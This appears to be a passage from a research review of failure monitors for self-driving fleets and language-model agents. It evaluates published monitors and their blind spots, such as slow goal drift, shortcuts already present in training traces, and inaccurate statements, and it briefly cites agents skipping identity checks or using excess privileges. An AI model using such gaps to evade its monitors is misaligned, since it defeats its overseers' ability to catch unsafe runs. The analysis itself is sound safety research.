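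In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said its cars recognized the dark signals in the vast majority of cases. The cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases, a car sends a request to a remote worker and waits for confirmation that it may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed.

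The city's account, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), adds what happened to the emergency services. Together the two filings give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation behind the power cut and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| 17:00 | Requests for confirmation begin to exceed their usual number markedly |
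| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives the most reports about stuck cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they could not proceed without help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* counts at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car by hand.

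The cars noticed the dark signals and responded cautiously, and that caution caused much of the trouble. A better novelty detector in each car would therefore have done little about the backlog of requests to remote workers. If the workers can answer 20 requests per minute and 18 arrive, hardly any car waits. If 25 arrive, the queue grows by five per minute, and after an hour a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. A false-alarm rate measured one car at a time doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't measure how many cars will request help at once.

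The unfamiliar situation was easier to recognize in the records of the whole fleet. The cars were built to handle one dark signal, but it is not normal for hundreds of them to send requests about dark signals within minutes. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in such requests, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that the cars send fewer. An alert at 17:00 would have come 14 minutes before the ambulance set out and 55 minutes before Waymo suspended rides, but more than two and a half hours too late for the firefighters at the substation.

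Outsiders could not have built this monitor because they don't have the traces. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo declined to say at a January 2026 hearing how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Waymo released the totals three weeks later, but the city still doesn't have the location and duration of each stop.

### Approved conditions and familiar conditions

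Every self-driving service has an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions a vehicle is approved for, which can include areas, road types, speeds and weather. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles publishes a description of each company's domain, and a company that applies to carry passengers without a driver must submit a map of its domain.

A monitor for leaving this domain checks the car's situation against a written list. A learned novelty score compares the situation with past traces, and the two can disagree in both directions:

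| | Well covered by the traces | Barely covered by the traces |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the approved domain** | an ordinary trip downtown | a citywide power cut on approved streets |
| **Outside the approved domain** | an ordinary street one block past the boundary | a mountain road in another state |

The street past the boundary looks like thousands of others, so its novelty score stays low, but a map check raises an alarm at once. During the power cut, the map check would not have raised an alarm because the cars were on streets where they were allowed to drive.

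Approval can also change suddenly. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that California barred Waymo's cars from state freeways in November 2026, after three of them drove into restricted construction zones. An order like that puts every freeway off limits, but the recorded freeway trips and any scores calculated from them stay the same.

It is also easier to forecast when a car will cross a written limit. If the planned route crosses the boundary in two kilometers and the car is driving at 60 kilometers per hour, the monitor can warn two minutes before the car leaves its domain. To do this it needs the route and the map, much as the successful monitor in the corridor needed the robot's planned commands. A monitor that uses a novelty score can't forecast this way, because the score doesn't correspond to a boundary on a map.

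#### Closed freeway lanes

During the power cut, uncertainty made cars stop at dark signals, but in construction zones they kept going. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because their software reportedly could not recognize construction zones and ramp closures on freeways (ABC13 Houston, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). The cars had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

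The closure signs came before the closed lanes, so they could be observed before the car entered. A learned score still might not have reacted, because a freeway with a sign and a row of cones looks much like any other freeway, and cones often stand beside open lanes. A monitor has to connect the sign with the lane that the car plans to use.

In November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because cars had again entered closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) also describes a second recall, for cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. By then, Waymo's records already contained the closed-lane incidents behind the June recall, so a novelty score fitted to all those records would, if anything, have been a little less likely to flag the next closed lane. Keeping the incidents out of the training data would avoid this,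 but someone would first have to label them as dangerous.

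## What have benchmarks of language-model agents shown?

Researchers can have a language-model agent attempt the same task many times and log every tool call. Public benchmarks therefore contain thousands of complete traces, usually labeled as successes or failures. Several monitors predict these labels well, but a re-examination from October 2026 found that such scores largely reflect which tasks are hard. Early in a run, the monitors it tested could hardly predict which attempts at the same task would fail.

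### High scores from labeled runs

Cho and colleagues replayed each trace through their automaton and recorded how often the agent visited each state, how long its messages were in that state, and how often errors occurred. They added the cross-entropy and related measures of surprise, then trained a classifier on labeled runs. The table shows how well the classifier ranked held-out traces.

| Dataset | What the agent does | AUROC |
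|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench telecom | customer service | 0.941 |
| WebArena | web browsing | 0.903 |
| ATBench | various tasks, labeled safe or unsafe | 0.894 |
| AgentNet | desktop programs | 0.890 |
| tau2-bench airline | customer service | 0.864 |
| SWE-agent | fixing bugs in code | 0.799 |
| tau2-bench retail | customer service | 0.779 |
| OSWorld | desktop programs | 0.774 |

These scores are for complete traces. On SWE-agent, the most useful feature was whether the agent reached the state in which it submits its work, which is known only when it is too late to intervene. The AUROC on SWE-agent fell from 0.773 with complete traces to 0.726 with the first half of each trace and 0.66 with the first quarter. Cho and colleagues also shuffled the traces before dividing them into training and test sets. The customer-service traces come from four models that attempted identical tasks, so the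 training set probably included other runs of most of the test tasks.

They also built a simple alarm for SWE-agent that sounds when the agent spends most of its steps going in circles. On average, it sounded after 32% of the run. It caught 95.5% of failures, and 85.9% of its alarms were correct. But SWE-agent fails so often that an alarm on every run would be correct 84.3% of the time. The figures imply that the alarm also sounded in about 84% of successful runs.

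Huang and colleagues designed PrefixGuard to work on partial traces. It turns each step into a short record of the action, tool, arguments, result and status, and a recurrent network updates its estimate of the risk that the run will fail within the next $H$ steps. A small $H$ trains the network to recognize the last few steps of failed runs, whereas an unlimited $H$ trains it to predict failure from every step of those runs, including steps long before anything went wrong.

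PrefixGuard was tested with six values of $H$ on four benchmarks. With thresholds meant to flag 10% of successful runs, it caught between 56% and 93% of failures, depending on the benchmark. Its average lead was 15% to 39% of the run, compared with 3% to 12% for the other methods. The other methods included DeepLog and LogBERT, which look for unusual sequences in computer logs and so resemble a monitor that has only traces. They caught between 8% and 56% of failures, mostly just before the run ended.

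PrefixGuard learned from outcome labels, and Huang and colleagues state that its performance on unseen tasks and agents has not been measured. Tracking the order of steps also made little difference. A simpler network that pooled the step records and kept no running memory scored within 2.5 percentage points of PrefixGuard on every benchmark. Most of the information seems to be in the content of individual steps, which can reveal which task the agent is working on.

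### A monitor that learned only from healthy runs

Dubey fitted a monitor to healthy runs alone. It predicts measurements of each step from the steps before, including a numerical summary of the text, the probabilities of the agent's words, and data such as the tool and the response time. (Leaving out the word probabilities made no difference to the AUROC, so a company that rents its model wouldn't miss them.) The monitor then adds up the surprise over time with a method called CUSUM:

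$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - \kappa)$$

Here $z_t$ is the surprise at step $t$ compared with healthy runs, and $\kappa$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose $\kappa = 0.5$ and the alarm sounds when the total exceeds 4. One odd step with $z_t = 3$ raises the total from 0 to only 2.5, and ordinary steps with $z_t = 0$ then bring it back down. If every step has $z_t = 1$, the total grows by 0.5 per step and the alarm sounds at the ninth step.

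The monitor can therefore detect small shifts that persist, but it needs enough steps to add them up. It missed agents that drifted slowly away from their goal, because each step remained predictable from the ones before. On AFTraj-2K, a benchmark from another research group, it had an AUROC of 0.745 but detected only 4.8% of failures at a 5% false-alarm target. Of the failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of going wrong. When at least nine steps remained, the monitor detected 51% of failures.

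Dubey also injected failures into live runs with real tools. Detection rates varied across nine collections of runs:

| Injected failure | Share of runs detected |
|---|---|
| agent repeats itself | 48–100% |
| errors spread from one tool call to the next | 17–100% |
| tool returns malformed data | 5–50% |
| search returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

A wrong document changes the facts an agent works with but may not change how the agent behaves. Adding measurements of the tool results, such as whether a document is relevant to the query, raised the detection of corrupted content from 27% to 58%.

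The monitors did worse on failures that nobody had injected. In 30 runs with unusually random word choice, the agents failed 11 times, and the monitors ranked those failures no better than chance. In seven of the 11, the agent stopped without giving an answer, and a five-line program that checks for a final answer caught all seven.

In a larger comparison, another simple program used the tool results the agent had received to recompute the total the agent reported. It caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 correct runs, while the learned monitor caught 54% and flagged 17% of correct runs. Adding a check that the agent had made every required call raised the program's detection rate from 60% to 96%. These programs need someone to specify the task's requirements, which ordinary traces don't contain.

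#### A change of language model

Dubey moved the monitor from an agent built on Qwen 2.5 to one built on Llama 3.1 and kept the tasks and tools the same. The AUROC fell to 0.527, and 75% of healthy runs triggered an alarm. After Dubey recalibrated the monitor on healthy Llama runs, the AUROC rose to 0.885.

The new model's behavior was missing from the records, so the monitor correctly flagged it as new. But the alerts were useless as warnings of failure until the operator had collected healthy runs from the new agent.

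### Mistakes written by language models

Real failures are hard to collect and label, so some researchers create artificial ones. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) trained a network on 5,752 normal sequences of agent steps to reconstruct each sequence and match it to its task. GPT-5 then inserted one to three unsuitable steps into other normal sequences. For example, an agent handling a customer's phone plan suddenly searches for new applications to download.

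Advani did not train the network on these anomalies but used some of them to choose the alarm threshold. On the test set, the network caught 91% of the altered sequences and flagged about 5% of the normal ones. The inserted steps lengthened the altered sequences, which may have made them easier to detect.

Advani then tested the monitor on traces from two outside collections. It flagged 86% of the traces in RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 92% in a collection of failures by teams of agents. Neither collection contained normal runs, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. If an agent writes out its plan before acting, a monitor like this could in principle raise an alarm before the first step. Advani reported that the monitor took 32 milliseconds per sequence, but did not measure how far in advance it warned of failures.

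Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, trained a model on examples of anomalies. They made these by changing one step of a successful run and having a language model continue from there. The changes included faulty reasoning, pointless detours and carrying on after the task was finished. Using about 63,000 runs, half of them altered, they fine-tuned a small language model to detect altered runs and identify the faulty step.

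Fine-tuning raised the model's macro-F1 score, which averages performance on normal and altered runs, from 70.4% to 81.8%. The fine-tuned model correctly identified and described the faulty step in 54% of cases, up from 6%.

Liu and colleagues also trained a version of the monitor on mathematics, reasoning, coding and web tasks, then tested it in an unseen environment, on tasks in which an agent acts in a physical setting. It scored 83.1%, almost as high as a version that had trained on such tasks (83.8%), but it was worse at finding the faulty step (38% correct against 53%).

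This is encouraging, because a monitor has to work in situations its training data don't cover. But the anomalies in the new environment were made the same way as those in training. In the altered runs, a language model wrote everything after the change, while the normal runs came from a collection of expert demonstrations. The monitor may have learned to recognize that difference in style as well as the mistakes.

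| Monitor | Learned from | Set its threshold or labels with | Tested on something new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | successes and failures | real outcomes | other models on the same tasks |
| PrefixGuard, Huang and colleagues | successes and failures | real outcomes | unseen tasks and agents unmeasured |
| Dubey | healthy runs | healthy runs | another model, outside benchmarks |
| Advani | normal sequences | synthetic anomalies | outside collections without normal runs |
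| Liu and colleagues | normal runs and synthetic anomalies | synthetic anomalies | one unseen environment |

Synthetic anomalies have one advantage over real failures for testing monitors. The normal and altered runs come from the same tasks, so a monitor can't score well just by recognizing which tasks are hard.

### Recognizing a hard task or a failing run

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two tasks from Django, a web framework. The same agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor could ignore the runs and give every attempt at the easy task a failure risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard task 0.9.

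There are ten failed runs and ten successful ones, which makes 100 pairs:

| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| hard task | easy task | 81 | 81 |
| hard task | hard task | 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| easy task | easy task | 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| easy task | hard task | 1 | 0 |

The *pooled* AUROC, which uses all the pairs, is 90/100, or 0.90. The within-task AUROC is 0.50 because it uses only the 18 same-task pairs, which are all ties.

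In general, the pooled AUROC is a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{pool}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

Here $w$ is the share of pairs that come from the same task and model, and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is the AUROC for all other pairs. In the Django example $w$ is 0.18, but it shrinks quickly as a benchmark grows. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a $w$ of about 0.0007 for a benchmark with 500 tasks and ten attempts at each. If a monitor on that benchmark improved from chance to perfect within tasks and stayed the same across tasks, its pooled AUROC would rise by only 0.0003.

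They analyzed several large collections with repeated attempts. The two largest contain coding runs, about 80,000 by SWE-agent with three Llama-3 models and about 67,000 from SWE-rebench with Qwen3-Coder. They tested their own predictors, rebuilt Cho and colleagues' automaton, and ran two monitors with published code, EarlyEval and Dubey's.

| Predictor | Runs | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
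|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the task, run ignored | SWE-agent | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Task description and repository name | SWE-agent | 0.598 | 0.500 |
| Automaton after one turn | SWE-agent | 0.565 | 0.507 |
| Features of the first 5 turns | SWE-agent | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Features of the first 20 turns | SWE-agent | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Features of the first 2 to 20 turns | SWE-rebench | 0.66–0.67 | 0.49–0.50 |
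| EarlyEval before the agent acts | SWE-rebench | up to 0.72 | 0.500 |
| EarlyEval at the end of the run | SWE-rebench | up to 0.77 | below 0.58 |
| Dubey's monitor after more than 30 steps | SWE-rebench | 0.58–0.60 | 0.55–0.57 |

The predictor in the first row needs earlier attempts at the same task, so it can't rate a new task. It shows how high a predictor can score without any information about the run. On complete traces, the rebuilt automaton reached a pooled AUROC of 0.806, close to the published 0.799, so a faulty reconstruction probably doesn't explain the automaton's poor result.

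LiveClawBench is a collection with 17 models and tasks from ten fields. Predicting whether a run would fail from the failure rate of the same model's other attempts gave a pooled AUROC of 0.894, and adding everything in the current trace raised it to 0.923. Most of the predictive performance therefore came from information available before the run began.

Customer-service benchmarks have the same structure. Across 18 combinations of task type, model and agent settings in tau2-bench, the failure rate of other attempts at the same task was enough to predict failure with a median AUROC of 0.855. Cho and colleagues got their highest score, 0.941, on this benchmark. That score may partly reflect information about individual runs, but nobody can tell how much without a within-task figure.

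The same doubt applies to their finding that a classifier trained on one model's runs can predict another model's failures. The average AUROC fell only from 0.877 to 0.786 when the model changed. The models attempted the same tasks, so a classifier that recognized the hard ones would also transfer well.

#### Access to the model's activations

Naagarajan and Streif found an agent's internal states more informative than its transcript, suggesting that better data might help. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this with two open models by replaying the first one to ten turns of coding runs and training classifiers on the activations. The average within-task AUROC was close to chance, at 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. The activations did reveal which code repository the agent was working on, in some cases perfectly.

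A weak signal could still exist. For one of the models, the data were enough to rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.55 or more, but not one of 0.53. The classifiers were also linear, so they could have missed information that the model stores nonlinearly.

### Checkpoints that reveal the future

Many studies test monitors early in a run by reporting how well they do after a fixed percentage of it, such as 25%. Nobody can tell when a live run has reached that point, because its final length is still unknown.

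Suppose a successful run takes 20 steps and a failed one takes 100. At the 25% mark, the monitor receives 5 steps of the successful run and 25 steps of the failed one. It can separate them by counting steps, because the researcher used each run's final length to decide how much of its trace to show. A live monitor at step 5 would have 5 steps of either run, so the count would not separate them.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that the automaton's AUROC was 0.630 at the 25% mark of a run but 0.566 at a fixed turn with about the same amount of trace. The run's final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.614, so leaked information about length explains much of the difference. Cho and colleagues' results for the first quarter and first half of a trace also use checkpoints that depend on the final length, so they are probably too high.

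Comparing runs at fixed checkpoints also has a problem, because short runs drop out. By turn 20, only the longer runs are left, and they may be easier to tell apart. To rule this out, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues followed a fixed set of 63,657 SWE-agent runs, all at least ten turns long. The within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so the signal grows as a run progresses.

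### Stronger agents give less away

The signal also depends on which model is acting. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, the within-task AUROC tended to fall as the models became more capable, with a correlation of −0.66. It was 0.832 for the weakest model but no better than chance for the two strongest, at 0.444 and 0.490. Among the Llama-3 models, the AUROC after ten turns was 0.636 for the smallest and 0.569 for the largest.

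A weak agent may fail by repeating a command or calling a nonexistent tool, which is easy to see in a trace, while a strong agent is more likely to carry out a sensible-looking plan based on a wrong assumption. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the models differ in more than ability. Still, results from older models such as Llama-3 probably overstate how well the same monitors would work on current agents.

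### When does it pay to stop a run?

Stopping a run early saves money if the run was going to fail and wastes money if it was going to succeed. Let $p$ be the share of runs that succeed and $s$ the share of a run's cost that stopping saves. If all runs cost the same, stopping increases the number of successes per dollar only when

$$\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}} > \frac{1 - sp}{s(1-p)}$$

where TPR is the share of failures that the monitor stops and FPR the share of successes. If the monitor stops runs after a quarter of their cost, then $s = 0.75$. When half of all runs succeed, it has to stop failures at more than 1.7 times the rate at which it stops successes. When 90% succeed, the ratio has to exceed 4.3. A monitor with an AUROC near 0.5 has a ratio of about 1.

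Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested real monitors by replaying recorded runs with a fixed budget of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. In one set of runs with a budget of two million tokens, working through the tasks in turn solved 53 of them, while choosing the tasks with the best chance of success per token solved 162.

They then let the automaton stop runs after five turns. The number of solved tasks fell by 0.6 to 4.2, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Using the automaton without a good choice of tasks was no better than working through the tasks in turn.

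They simulated monitors of different quality to find out how good a monitor would have to be. In their main replay, stopping runs began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens and 0.93 with five million. Early monitors had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.55. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

These thresholds apply when a monitor is used to save computation. A weaker monitor can be worth using to prevent harm if it is better than chance.

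#### More favorable results

Other systems have saved computation. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues describe FailFast–RestartSmart, which stops unpromising coding runs and restarts them. It cut token use by 14.6% to 20.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Its training compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, which should help it learn how runs differ and not just how tasks differ. It also learns from progress on software tests and raises no alarm in the first 20 steps, so its success is consistent with the finding that useful signals come late.

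The web-agent monitor in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* is another promising case because it uses only observable traces. Unlike an overall success rate, its labels for uncorrected critical errors describe what happened in a particular run. However, both systems had examples of failure to learn from.

Predicting failures well doesn't guarantee that intervening will help. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a study in which a critic predicted failures well on recorded runs. When the critic was allowed to interrupt the agent, it lowered the agent's success rate because it disrupted runs that would have recovered.

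### Why confidence comes late

An agent's stated confidence, or the probabilities of its words, might show that it is in trouble before its actions do. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had agents state their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step of long research tasks, such as identifying a person from scattered clues on the web. The study tested five open models on three benchmarks, with eight runs per task, and also calculated several measures from the probabilities of the agents' words.

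At the end of a run, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal, including stated confidence, exceeded 0.60, and at 90% of the run all were still below 0.70. Combining the signals didn't help.

One reason is that agents often drop one line of search and try another, which Li and colleagues call *path switching*. In one example, an agent had to find a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for the ambassador clue, then the Nobel clue, then both together, and its confidence fell from 70% to 55%. The next page it opened was about the right man, and its final confidence was 95%. An alarm set at 60% would have stopped the run one step before it found him.

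Such changes occurred in 87% of runs on BrowseComp, the English web-search benchmark, with an average of 8.5 changes per run. Before the last change, confidence was almost unrelated to the outcome, with correlations below 0.15, but five steps after it, the correlations were between 0.3 and 0.5. But a monitor can't simply wait for the last change, because it can't determine whether another will follow.

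Actions that leave lasting effects may make early signals more useful. Li and colleagues found fewer changes of direction on TerminalBench, where agents run commands that can create or alter files, and higher scores halfway through:

| Tasks and model | AUROC halfway | AUROC at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Web research, average of all models | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| TerminalBench, GLM-4.7 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| TerminalBench, Qwen3.5-122B | 0.78 | 0.87 |
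| TerminalBench, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.66 | 0.85 |

All these figures compare runs of different tasks, so some of the signal may again reflect task difficulty. The halfway point of a run is also known only after the run ends, so an operator couldn't act at exactly that moment.

For research tasks, Li and colleagues recommend waiting until a run ends and restarting it if the agent's final confidence is low. With a similar number of steps, this gave more correct answers than having the agent stop and reflect whenever its confidence dropped. Restarting works because reading web pages does no damage, but an agent that has already sent a payment or deleted a database can't undo the harm by starting again.

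### One automaton for four language models

Cho and colleagues built a single automaton from the customer-service traces of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It could replay each model's traces perfectly. They conclude that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the order of an agent's actions more than the language model does.

The result is partly due to how the automaton was built, because it contains every common transition that any of the four models made. Like the automata built from a single model's traces, it hardly reacts when an operator switches models, which is a drawback in a monitor. It also raises no alarm if one model starts to behave badly in a way that another already did. For example, if one model skips an identity check in 2% of its runs, that is enough to put the shortcut in the automaton. If another model then starts to skip the check in half of its runs,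 the automaton already contains every transition involved. An operator could notice the change by comparing frequencies over many runs, but not by looking for unseen transitions in a single run.

When the model changed, Dubey's monitor raised alarms on most healthy runs. It measures wording and response times, which differ between models even when they call the same tools.

Cho and colleagues built separate automata from successful and failed customer-service benchmark runs and found that the two had the same structure. The failed runs took the same steps with different frequencies. A monitor that looks only for new states or transitions would therefore have missed these failures.

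In the coding runs, by contrast, SWE-agent's successful runs visited 9 of the 25 states, while its failed runs visited all 25. But successes made up only about 16% of the traces, so they had fewer chances to include rare states. The 16 states that occurred only in failures were unusual forms of tool output, not recognizable kinds of dangerous behavior.

### Labels for harm and for novelty

Most of these benchmarks record whether the agent completed its task. As the simulated shop showed, an agent can complete a task while breaking a rule, so a monitor that scores well at predicting failure may not be able to predict harm.

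ATBench is more relevant because its labels mark runs as safe or unsafe. Cho and colleagues trained on labels of this kind and reached an AUROC of 0.894 on ATBench. Dubey's monitor, which was designed to learn without examples of failure, reached 0.779 on the 604 runs that had at least four steps. It detected 31% of the unsafe runs overall, 51% of those in which the agent used more privileges than it needed, and 4% of those in which it gave inaccurate information. So a monitor of this kind can detect some unsafe actions, but it misses most harm in what the agent says. ATBench doesn't mark when the unsafe behavior in a run began, so these results include no lead times. Neither study reports a within-task score for ATBench.

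None of the studies in this section compared the time of an alarm with the moment when a run first left the situations covered by the traces the monitor learned from. The tests with a new environment or a new language model come closest, but those runs were unfamiliar from the first step, so there was no familiar stretch in which a monitor could have given a warning.
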